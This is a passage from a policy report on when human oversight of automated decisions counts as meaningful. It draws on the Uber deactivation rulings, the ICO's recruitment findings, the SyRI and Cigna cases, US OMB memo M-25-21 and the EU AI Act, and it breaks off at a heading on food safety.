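The accuracy of a decision does not prove whether oversight worked. Suppose the benefits office's standard requires caseworkers to read every file and catch at least 60% of errors. Caseworkers who read every file and catch 30 of the week's 50 errors conform, even though 20 wrong decisions go out. If they sign everything unread, the office does not conform, even if every decision is right.

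A claimant can therefore complain that the decision was wrong or that nobody made it properly, and either complaint can succeed without the other. In a lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna, a judge dismissed the patients' claim for benefits but let claims about the review process go ahead, according to the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, looked only at process when it studied automated recruitment. Its *Key findings* explains that the study did not cover outcomes or describe actual harm to applicants.

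### Six kinds of failure

Court rulings, regulators' findings and unresolved complaints suggest six ways human oversight can fail. These six carry different weight, because some come from court rulings and others are only allegations.

| Failure | In the benefits office | Case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human | Refusals go out automatically | Uber's deactivation of drivers between 2018 and 2022 | Regulator's finding, under appeal |
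| Symbolic review | Caseworkers sign whatever the system recommends | Three Uber drivers accused of fraud; low-scoring job applicants in the UK | Court ruling; regulator's general finding about unnamed employers |
| No authority | A manager forbids overrides | Polish employment offices; possibly Australia's aged-care algorithm | Account by the EDPS; public criticism |
| No information | Caseworkers cannot find out why the system flagged a claimant | SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud | Court ruling against the legislation behind the system |
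| No time | Each caseworker signs thousands of claims an hour | Cigna's denial of health insurance claims | Allegation, which Cigna denies |
| No evidence | The office cannot show what its caseworkers did | The same three Uber drivers | Court ruling |

A single oversight arrangement can fail in several ways. A caseworker with too little time will probably give only symbolic approval, and an office that keeps no records may be unable to show whether this happened.

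### Uber's automatic deactivations

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Deactivation for suspected fraud was temporary, but persistently low ratings could end a driver's access permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were inactive. The AP found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about how it made such decisions.

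The case began in France, where a human rights group complained to the data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

The AP found that no human was involved at any point before the deactivation. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The systems treated unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them as possible signs of fraud. A reviewer could have asked the driver about a detour and learned, for example, that the usual road was closed. The breach was letting software deactivate drivers without human involvement. The GDPR doesn't prohibit scoring or deactivating drivers, as the trade publication PPC Land points out.

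The official summaries include this finding but not the evidence for it. In principle, it is easier to prove that no human was involved than that human involvement was too weak, because an investigator can trace what the software does after it flags a driver. Uber ran the systems and made the decisions, so there was no separate deployer to share the blame.

Uber disputes the finding and the size of the fine. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also said that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute suspensions. It called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

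The number of drivers matters to the size of the fine, but a solely automated decision can be unlawful even if it affects only one person. The length of the suspensions could matter more, because the prohibition covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Whether Uber automated permanent deactivations is a factual dispute, but the finding about temporary ones could stand even if Uber won it.

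Uber has stopped the conduct, according to the European Data Protection Board. Uber has appealed, and no court had given a final ruling by 8 October 2026.

### Uber's two reviewers

Uber did describe a human review in an earlier case, brought by four drivers whose accounts it had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings.

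In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that Uber's process for deactivating accounts included meaningful human intervention. The court relied on Uber's explanation that specialists investigated each signal and that two employees had to agree before deactivating an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) quotes the court's finding that the human intervention was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court therefore held that the decisions were solely automated and that Uber had broken Article 22 of the GDPR. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a London barristers' chambers, singled out the court's rejection of Uber's "humans in the loop" as significant.

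Several pieces of evidence counted against Uber. In its privacy statement, Uber said that it made automated decisions when deactivating users it had identified as fraudulent. Its messages to the three drivers did not mention any specific conduct. Uber did not explain to the court how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side.

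In the fourth driver's case, however, the court found real human intervention plausible because Uber had interviewed the driver beforehand and its message described the behaviour behind the deactivation.

Biber adds that the court considered the risk team's location in Kraków, Poland. Location alone is weak evidence, because an employee in Kraków can read a file as carefully as one in Amsterdam. Distance matters more if it stops reviewers from speaking to drivers or learning about local conditions.

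The two courts disagreed about how much Uber had to prove. The District Court accepted a description of a procedure that would have been meaningful if employees followed it. The Court of Appeal wanted to know what the employees had done in these cases. Auditors would say that Uber had described the control's design but had not shown that it operated.

The ruling leaves open the possibility that the employees investigated all three drivers carefully but left no evidence of it that Uber could show the court. An auditor should distinguish this from a failure to examine the files, because careful reviewers may only need to keep better records, while reviewers who ignore the evidence need to change how they review cases. The distinction did not help Uber, because Uber was claiming that a human had been involved and had to show it.

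An interview is useful evidence, but like any hearing it becomes symbolic if nothing the driver says could change the result.

The Court of Appeal also found that Uber had wrongly withheld information about the automated decisions from the three drivers. Uber had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help people evade its fraud checks. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court ruled that Uber had not complied with the April decision and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Uber still maintained that human teams had reviewed the deactivations, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*.

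### Job applicants nobody reads

The ICO found symbolic human review in ordinary recruitment. The main finding of its *Recruitment rewired* is that many employers who automate parts of recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions. The evidence came from more than 30 employers who spoke to the regulator voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026.

Most of these employers believed their tools only supported human decisions. A typical tool scored an applicant's suitability for the job by analysing their written answers or skills tests. Employers generally said that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went through to the next stage. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence often suggested otherwise, because managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring applicants.

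In the ICO's case study, a tool labels applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see everyone's answers and was trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager concentrates on the green applicants, reads some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of red applicants as solely automated, even though a human clicked to reject them.

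The manager in this example has training, information and authority, so someone using a checklist might find nothing wrong. The failure is in how the manager uses them. The manager also treats applicants for the same job unevenly, giving a proper human assessment only to the green ones. An auditor who sampled only successful applications would see careful review in every file.

The number of applications helps to explain this behaviour. In one of the ICO's examples, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If each application took three minutes to read, reading them all would take 500 hours, while reading the 500 with the highest scores would take 25. The company could fill every job from those 500 and be pleased with its hires, but it would never find out whether the tool had wrongly rejected someone better.

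The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK human resources and talent professionals in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely.

The ICO's findings are weaker than a ruling against a named company, because the regulator calls its work voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and does not identify any employer or tool. But the gap between the employers' beliefs and their practice is more convincing because they had no obvious reason to volunteer evidence against their own position. Employers who agree to talk to a regulator may also be more careful than those who don't. MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026) reports that 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations.

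Responsibility falls mainly on employers, as the deployers. Many developers had not designed or marketed their tools for making decisions, but employers used them that way. The ICO still expects developers to review their designs and marketing. For example, a dashboard that puts applicants marked red on the last page makes it easy for a manager to stop before reaching them.

The employers wrongly believed that they were not automating decisions, so they committed a further breach by not introducing the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. An employer can either review every applicant properly or automate with safeguards, but some of these employers were doing neither.

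### When the reviewer cannot change the result

A reviewer without authority may notice an error but be unable to correct it. According to PPC Land, the AP argued in draft guidance from March 2025 that reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when the case warrants it. Under the draft, never using that authority may therefore also be a failure.

In the Polish employment offices, the software allowed overrides but some managers discouraged or forbade them, so the deployer was responsible. An investigator would have had to interview staff or read internal messages to discover what the managers had done.

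The dispute over Australia's aged-care algorithm may involve the same kind of failure. An assessor who disagrees with the algorithm has authority only if they can change what the person receives. Without that power, the assessor is not an overseer, however accurate the algorithm is. Critics question whether the algorithm matches qualified assessors, but inaccuracy alone would not show that oversight had failed.

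Responsibility would depend on what prevented the change. If the software had no way to enter a different result, the provider would have failed to build an override and the deployer would have chosen a system without one. If the software allowed the change but government rules prohibited it, the government would be responsible. An auditor could find out by asking an assessor to change the result in a test case and then checking what support the system awarded.

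### When the reviewer cannot see the reasons

The best-known ruling about missing information concerns SyRI, a system that Dutch public bodies used to link people's data and flag those who might be committing welfare fraud. In February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. As Biber explains, the legislation gave too little information about the system's risk indicators, its method of analysis and how it generated its decision trees.

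The judgment also quotes official advice about systems that learn from data. According to that advice, a public body cannot properly justify a decision that relies partly on a link the system has found if the human user does not understand why the system found it. In the benefits office, a caseworker who saw only "high fraud risk" beside a claimant's name would lack that understanding.

The SyRI judgment is only indirect evidence about overseers, because the court ruled on the legislation and did not examine how individual officials used the reports. The court also declined to decide whether the reports were automated decisions under Article 22. The text of the law showed that information was missing, so the claimants did not have to prove that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. The state was responsible, having written the rules and used the system.

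Italian courts dealt with a similar lack of information after an algorithm assigned thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that the rule behind an automated decision must be fully knowable. According to Biber, this required an explanation that judges and citizens could understand, but not disclosure of all the code. In September an administrative court in Lazio added that software may assist an official's judgement but never replace it.

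The teachers' case may have drawn so much notice because the results were wrong as well as the process. If the algorithm had sent every teacher to the right town but nobody could explain how, the Council of State's objection would still have applied, but far fewer teachers would have had a reason to sue.

### Cigna's alleged 1.2 seconds

The lawsuit against Cigna concerns how much time doctors spent reviewing claims under a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". PxDx checks claims against the diagnosis codes and other criteria in Cigna's coverage policies. It sends claims that fail this check to Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, for review and sign-off.

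The patients allege that the doctors signed denials in batches and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, a figure from a 2023 ProPublica investigation. Cigna calls the figure inaccurate. It says its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

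No court has decided whether the allegation is true. In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss. At that stage, Courthouse News explains, a judge decides only whether the patients have stated a plausible legal claim. He removed three of the six patients from the case because, according to Cigna, PxDx had not evaluated their insurance claims.

Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that none of the six plaintiffs had alleged enough facts to support a claim for denied benefits. According to Cigna's account of the order, they could not point to anything in their health plans that required payment or prohibited a system like PxDx. The judge allowed them to amend that claim, but they chose not to.

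The remaining three patients could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to run their health plans in the members' interests. Two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. That claim relies on a state provision that the patients say requires licensed physicians, not computers, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary.

Cigna's defence is partly about whether the denials were correct. Cigna quotes a line from the ProPublica article that describes PxDx as a cheap way to identify claims the company had a right to deny. If that description is accurate, the denials may have been right under the insurance policies, but this does not fully answer a complaint that patients were entitled to a doctor's individual judgement and did not get it.

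Even if the patients prove the alleged 1.2 seconds, the parties could still disagree about whether the doctors had to judge if a particular patient needed the treatment or only confirm that a diagnosis code was missing from a list. A few seconds might be enough to confirm a missing code, although 1.2 seconds would be very short even for that. No doctor could read a patient's medical history and judge whether the patient needed the treatment that quickly.

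The best evidence would be system records showing when each doctor opened and signed each batch, and what was on the screen. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). If the patients are right, Cigna would be responsible, since it ran the process and used it on its own members' claims.

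One of the three patients left the case by agreement on 12 August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026), so only one of those remaining still has a claim under California law. The two remaining patients intend to ask the court to let them represent other Cigna members, and the parties proposed 29 October as the deadline for that request. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

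### What if the reviewer always agrees?

Constant agreement alone cannot show non-conformance, because the reviewer may be rubber-stamping or the system may simply be accurate. If a benefits system got one claim in 1,000 wrong, even a reviewer who judged every claim correctly would have about a 61% chance of agreeing with it 500 times in a row.

The fourth Uber driver's case supports this. The Court of Appeal accepted that a human had probably intervened because of the interview before the decision, even though Uber's employees agreed with the software and deactivated the account.

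However, a reviewer who never examines a decision cannot use its accuracy as a defence. The accounts of the Uber ruling do not suggest that the outcome depended on whether the software was right about the three drivers.

Seeded errors would show whether a caseworker who always agrees is reviewing the claims. Even if the caseworker passes that test, the reviews, at 15 minutes a claim, would take the office 250 hours a week to find one error on average. They would conform to the standard, but the office might do better to ask the regulator for permission to automate those decisions and use the time to hear claimants.

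### Is review on appeal enough?

Organisations accused of automating decisions often say that people can challenge the result. Uber said drivers could dispute suspensions. Cigna says its medical directors would overturn a denial if a patient appealed with information showing the treatment was necessary. The ICO found that many of the employers it spoke to had procedures for contesting a rejection and getting a human to intervene, and called these procedures a good basis to build on.

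Human review on appeal does not count as human involvement in the original decision. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at Uber's deactivations before they took effect. By the time a driver could object, their income had already stopped.

Whether providing human review only on request counts as non-conformance depends on the requirement. A UK employer that openly automates its rejections can lawfully wait until an applicant asks for human review, if it meets the other conditions for automated decisions. The same employer would fail if it told applicants that a manager had assessed everyone. A benefits office would also fail if it left human review to its appeals team, however good, when its standard requires a caseworker to assess each claim before the decision.

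Appeals can also make oversight look better than it is. Suppose 25 of the office's 50 weekly errors are wrongful refusals, and five of those claimants appeal. If the appeals team corrects all five, it has a perfect record on the cases it sees, but 20 people remain wrongly refused. The other 25 errors are payments to people who do not qualify and have no reason to appeal. The office has therefore corrected five of its 50 errors, a catch rate of 10%.

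## What must happen when the standard is not met?

After a non-conformance, an organisation has to stop the failure, repair its effects and prevent it from happening again. The deadline depends on the grade of the failure. For example, the certifier SQS allows three months for a major non-conformance. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, a certifier must verify that an organisation has dealt with a major non-conformance before granting a certificate. For a minor one, the certifier only has to accept the organisation's plan.

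If one caseworker signed three benefits claims unread on a busy afternoon, that would normally be a minor non-conformance. If auditors kept finding the same lapse, they could treat the series as major, because repeated failures to meet one requirement suggest that the system is at fault. If the whole team signed claims unread for months, the non-conformance would be major from the start.

ISO also distinguishes a correction, which fixes the failure itself, from a corrective action, which removes its cause. If a claimant was wrongly refused because targets led caseworkers to sign decisions without reading them, paying the claimant is a correction and changing the targets is a corrective action. An organisation that makes only corrections will probably have to repeat them, because the cause of the failure remains.

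### Three months of unread refusals

Suppose the benefits office's AI system recommends refusing 200 of the 1,000 claims each week, and 25 of those refusals are wrong. A check of the logs shows that for 13 weeks all seven caseworkers read the recommendations to pay but signed the refusals in batches without reading the claims. The office has therefore refused 2,600 people, about 325 of them wrongly.

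The office first has to contain the failure. On the day it finds out, it should hold any unsent refusal letters, stop batch signing and preserve the logs. It should also pause any action based on the refusals, such as demands to repay earlier benefits. It can keep using the recommendations to pay if the logs show that caseworkers read those files.

The agency then has to correct the decisions already made. Reading 2,600 files at 15 minutes each takes 650 hours, the same time caseworkers would have spent reading them originally. Two extra caseworkers would need about nine weeks, so they should start with claimants who have no other income. They should decide each claim without seeing the original recommendation. Reviewing a random sample of 200 refusals would take only 50 hours and would show roughly how many were wrong, but it would miss about 300 wrongly refused claimants.

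The office should write to all 2,600 people, including those whose refusals were probably right, because nobody assessed their claims either. It should explain what happened, invite new information and tell them how the new decision affects the time limit for appeals. It should pay arrears to anyone wrongly refused, from the date they first qualified. National law determines whether the old refusals were void from the beginning or stand until the office replaces them.

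Carelessness is a poor explanation for all seven caseworkers behaving this way, though it might explain one. In this example, the caseworkers spent their time where a mistake would be noticed. Managers reviewed overpayments every month, but nobody counted wrongful refusals, and the software let caseworkers sign 50 refusals with one click.

To prevent a recurrence, the office should remove the batch button, report wrongful refusals alongside overpayments, and find the 50 hours a week needed to read refusals. A reminder to read every file would not fix any of these causes. The office should also check whether other teams have the same button and targets.

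Finally, the office has to verify that the changes worked. Seeding wrongful refusals among real claims would show whether caseworkers now catch them. It should repeat the test some months later, since people may be unusually careful just after an incident.

### The US rule for high-impact AI

US federal agencies must stop using an AI system that does not meet the standard, however minor the failure. The rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The memorandum gave agencies 365 days from 3 April 2025 to document seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI.

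AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights, safety, access to services or certain other interests. The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact, including decisions on benefits and federal hiring. As in the EU AI Act, a use can be high-impact even if a human oversees it.

| Minimum practice | What the agency must do |
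|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Test for expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, costs and effects on rights; obtain an independent internal review; have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Monitoring | Keep testing and periodically have people review the system for harm |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the particular system |
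| Human oversight | Provide "suitable" oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe |
| Remedies | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say |

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". But the rule sets no pass mark, so an agency could document its training and oversight without showing that its staff catch any errors.

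An agency can lawfully continue without all seven practices in three ways:

- **Determination:** An official documents that a presumed high-impact use does not meet the definition. None of the seven practices then applies.
- **Waiver:** The agency's chief AI officer waives one or more practices because they would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify each year that it is still valid.
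- **Pilot:** The chief AI officer certifies a trial of limited scale and duration. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

Agencies must publish summaries of their determinations and waivers. The memorandum does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices. It also creates no rights for the public, so a refused claimant could not rely on it alone to get a court to order a system switched off. The chief AI officer, who oversees compliance, must also promote AI within the agency.

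### What happened on 3 April 2026?

Some agencies stopped or withdrew systems at the deadline, but others missed it or reclassified their AI uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on an inquiry to 28 agencies.

| Result | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Said they had complied | Labor, Veterans Affairs and NASA |
| Had visible gaps | State, with no appeal information for two high-impact uses; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with one deployed use that did not meet every requirement |
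| Reclassified uses as not high-impact | EPA, for a records system; Energy, for two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot |
| Used a waiver | Energy, for the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos |
| Identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Small Business Administration |
| Posted no update and did not respond | Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation |

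These results rely heavily on the agencies' own accounts. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete and monitoring procedures were still in development. Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, and either retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment. Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short.

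The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) updated its AI inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several changes that made safeguards harder to check. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted its earlier entries on risk management. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence plate tool as a pilot, although DHS had said it became operational in September 2025. ICE also retired a system, in use since 2019, that scored how likely noncitizens were to abscond. The inventory does not show whether ICE retired it because of the deadline.

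Agencies rarely used waivers, perhaps because reclassifying a use exempts it from more requirements. A waiver leaves the other practices in force and must be recertified every year, while a determination that a use falls outside the definitions removes all seven practices. DHS had already relied on such determinations under the previous administration's similar rules. In December 2024, it reported no waivers and five extensions for deployed systems, but it had determined that 27 uses presumed to be covered fell outside the definitions.

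Some reclassifications are probably correct. A general office assistant such as Copilot might never be the principal basis for a decision about anyone. DHS also explained why it downgraded a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function. Outsiders can dispute that explanation, but they can't assess an unexplained downgrade.

### What did later audits find?

The Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact uses by the deadline and turned out to have no process for identifying them. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency's inspector general also found that its inventory omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector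 general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

The IRS also had documentation problems. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* describes an audit of five deployed high-impact AI uses that help the IRS select its work. Two had no documented impact assessment, and the other three had assessments that predated M-25-21. Staff said they had checked the data, but only one of the five uses had records of data quality tests.

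In September 2026 the IRS promised to complete the assessments by November, seven months after the deadline. The audit's recommendations, as ExecutiveGov reports them, were to finish the assessments and standardise data checks, and did not include switching the systems off in the meantime. In practice, then, a rule that requires agencies to stop using a system can end up requiring them only to complete the overdue assessments.

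### The consequences under the AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the provider, the deployer and public authorities separate duties when a high-risk system does not meet the requirements. For uses listed in Annex III, such as decisions about benefits, these duties apply from December 2027.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

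The deployer's duty to suspend use covers risks that may arise even when it follows the instructions. That wording fits a system that hides the claim file better than three months of refusals that nobody read. If the instructions told caseworkers to read every file, the office was not following them. It would already be breaching its other duties as a deployer, but it might argue that the duty to suspend did not apply. A minimum standard should therefore require suspension whenever oversight fails, whoever caused the failure.

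Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products, can investigate and order corrections under Article 79. They set a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company's response is inadequate, the authority must take provisional measures, such as restricting the system or withdrawing it from the national market. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the authority, whereas M-25-21 gives the public no rights.

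Providers or deployers that breach their main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a provider with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. The Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, are for prohibited practices, not poor oversight. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined, so a public benefits office might be ordered to correct its system but not fined.

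### Is it better to stop the activity or punish it later?

A rule that stops the activity limits the harm, while a fine can only deter or punish it. If the benefits office kept signing refusals unread during a year-long investigation, it would wrongly refuse another 1,300 people. Fines can also come years after the harm, as when the Dutch fined Uber in 2026 for deactivations between 2018 and 2022.

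Fines also deter poorly when detection is unlikely. Reading the refusals takes the office 50 hours a week, which costs about €78,000 a year at €30 an hour. If the office skipped this work and had a 10% chance of being caught each year, the fine would have to be above €780,000 for the expected penalty to exceed the saving. Raising the chance of detection to 50% would reduce that figure to €156,000. With regular inspections, a much smaller fine can therefore deter just as well.

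But stopping the system can do more harm than the failure if the organisation has no fallback. In the example, the system recommends paying 800 of the week's 1,000 claimants. If the office switched it off and decided nothing, those 800 would go unpaid, whereas leaving it on would wrongly refuse 25 people. The office needs enough staff and a tested procedure for deciding claims by hand. Without them, managers and regulators will be reluctant to enforce the rule.

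The two approaches work better together. Stopping protects future claimants, while a fine can remove the profit made before anyone noticed the failure. Neither compensates the people already refused, so the standard has to require compensation separately.

### Escaping the minimum by reclassification

The more demanding the requirements attached to a classification, the more reason an organisation has to find another one. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) advises that many uses of AI in federal hiring are generally not high-impact. These include tools that screen CVs and recommend candidates, provided that an official independently reviews the records and justifies the decision from them. The decision then rests on the official's own reasoning rather than the AI's output.

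OPM adds that if officials in practice approve outputs without independent review, agencies must treat the use as high-impact. It also expects agencies to check accuracy by sampling, especially when a result would remove an applicant from consideration. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes OPM's chief information officer as saying the advice was for "overly cautious" agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can strongly influence a hiring decision without being subject to the minimum practices.

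The objection is strongest where nobody has tested the reviewers. OPM says that asserting human review is not enough, and that the documented record must show that the official's independent judgement justified the decision. But a written justification does not show how often the official would catch a wrong recommendation. An agency should therefore have to test its officials on recommendations known to be wrong before claiming the exemption.

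The AI Act has a stronger deterrent. Under Article 80, an authority can examine a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk, order the provider to comply, and fine it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

Waivers can similarly weaken a rule. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a revised DHS directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on particular uses, such as relying solely on AI to make arrests or deny benefits. The officer must document the reasons and cannot override the law or government-wide policy, so M-25-21 still applies. In FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, objects that these waivers need no independent review or public notice and have no expiry date.

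### When the overseer takes the blame

An office under investigation may find it easiest to discipline the person who signed. That is reasonable if one caseworker ignored the files while six colleagues with the same workload read them. If all seven signed without reading the files, their replacements would probably do the same. Green warns that oversight policies shift blame from managers to operators, and this applies here because managers chose the targets and the software.

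Disciplining caseworkers can also hide later failures. Caseworkers who fear punishment may leave each file open for fifteen minutes without reading it, which would make the logs look better. They would also have less reason to report an unmanageable queue. The office could protect staff who promptly report their own lapses while still disciplining anyone who falsifies a record.

### Can penalties weaken oversight?

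Penalties can discourage an organisation from looking for its own failures. An office that plants errors to test its reviewers, and finds that they catch 40% of them, has created evidence against itself that it could have avoided by not testing. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring authorities to consider, when setting a fine, whether the organisation reported the breach and tried to reduce the harm. A minimum standard can go further by treating the absence of tests as itself a failure.

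Limits on penalties can weaken oversight too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models this for penalties in contracts, not for regulators' fines. In the model, a client buys expert work produced with AI from a provider that says skilled people can step in when the AI fails. The client cannot see whether those people can still do so. The provider can make its claim credible by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails.

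The sum has to exceed the client's loss because the client cannot prove every failure. If the loss is *v* and the client can prove a share *θ* of failures, the payment must be at least *v*/*θ* to compensate the client fully on average. If the loss is €10,000 and the client can prove 60% of failures, the provider must promise about €16,700. If courts enforce the promise only up to the actual loss, it is worth €6,000 per failure on average and is no longer evidence that the provider has capable people.

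English courts can enforce a penalty above the actual loss if it is proportionate to a legitimate interest. The model assumes that keeping capable people available could be such an interest, but that courts recognise it only where promises of this kind would work at the penalty level the market expects. Let *m* be that level as a multiple of the loss, and *F*(*m*) the share of cases in which it is high enough. If courts enforce the maximum multiple, 1 + *λ*, in those cases and only the loss in the rest, the average becomes

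*D*(*m*) = 1 + *λ* × *F*(*m*).

A fixed point is a value of *m* for which *D*(*m*) = *m*, so expectations and court decisions confirm each other. The value 1 is always a fixed point. If people expect courts to enforce only the loss, no promise works, so courts see no interest to protect and continue to enforce only the loss. Clients then will not pay extra for human backup, and providers stop maintaining it.

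For England, the model sets *λ* at 3, which gives stable values at 1 and 4 and a tipping point at about 1.77. If the market expects 2, promises work in about 46% of cases and the average rises to 2.38, then continues towards 4. If the market expects 1.6, promises work in only about 8% of cases and the average falls towards 1. Under the model's settings for the United States and Austria, 1 is the only stable value.

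A shortage of insurance can push a market below the tipping point, because a provider's promise is credible only if the provider can pay. In one simulation of a 20-period shortage, providers could cover only 1.5 times the value of a contract. Expected penalties fell to the actual loss and stayed there after insurance returned. A one-period shortage did no lasting damage. Random changes in expectations can allow the market to recover, but this may take a very long time.

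The model's main legal assumption is untested, since *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* identifies no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest. The model's numbers are calibrated rather than estimated, and its computer-checked proofs cover only part of the mathematics. The model also gives no reason to think that larger regulatory fines would improve oversight.

Parties can avoid the problem by making the payment part of the price, because the English rule on penalties does not cover price terms. The problem therefore does no more harm than the cost of drafting a different contract. If the benefits office hired an outside firm to review claims, it could agree a basic fee and pay more for each month in which the firm caught enough of the seeded errors.

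## How do other regulated industries set and enforce a minimum?

Other industries have long had to decide how well a safeguard must work before anyone may rely on it. Nuclear power, food production, casinos, financial reporting and process safety have each done so differently. Process safety aims to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots. It is the closest comparison with AI oversight because its engineers have to decide how far to trust a person to step in when an automated system goes wrong.

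### Nuclear power

A US reactor's licence sets minimum performance levels for its safety equipment. *Technical specifications*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a "limiting condition for operation" as the lowest level at which the plant can operate safely. If the equipment falls below that level, the company must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the licence permits. Exceeding a "safety limit", such as the one on coolant pressure, is more serious, and the company must shut down the reactor and get permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before restarting it.

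The limits come from each plant's safety analysis. In an example from an NRC training text, if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the licence sets the limit at 1,325.

Many safety systems have duplicate parts. A 1980 NRC letter explains that the limiting conditions generally require all of them to work, so that the plant can survive the failure of any one. When one part breaks, the plant is still protected but has no spare, so it can run for a short time while the company makes repairs.

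A typical nuclear plant licence requires two emergency diesel generators. If one fails, the company often has 72 hours to repair it. Within the first 24 hours, the company must rule out the same fault in the other generator or test that generator. If it misses the repair deadline, it has six hours to stop the reactor and 36 hours to cool it down.

An example with invented numbers shows why the deadline matters. Suppose the plant loses outside power once every 30 years on average, and the remaining generator fails to start 2% of the time. The chance of both happening within 72 hours is about 1 in 180,000. If the company took a year to repair the broken generator, the chance over that year would be about 1 in 1,500.

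### Food safety

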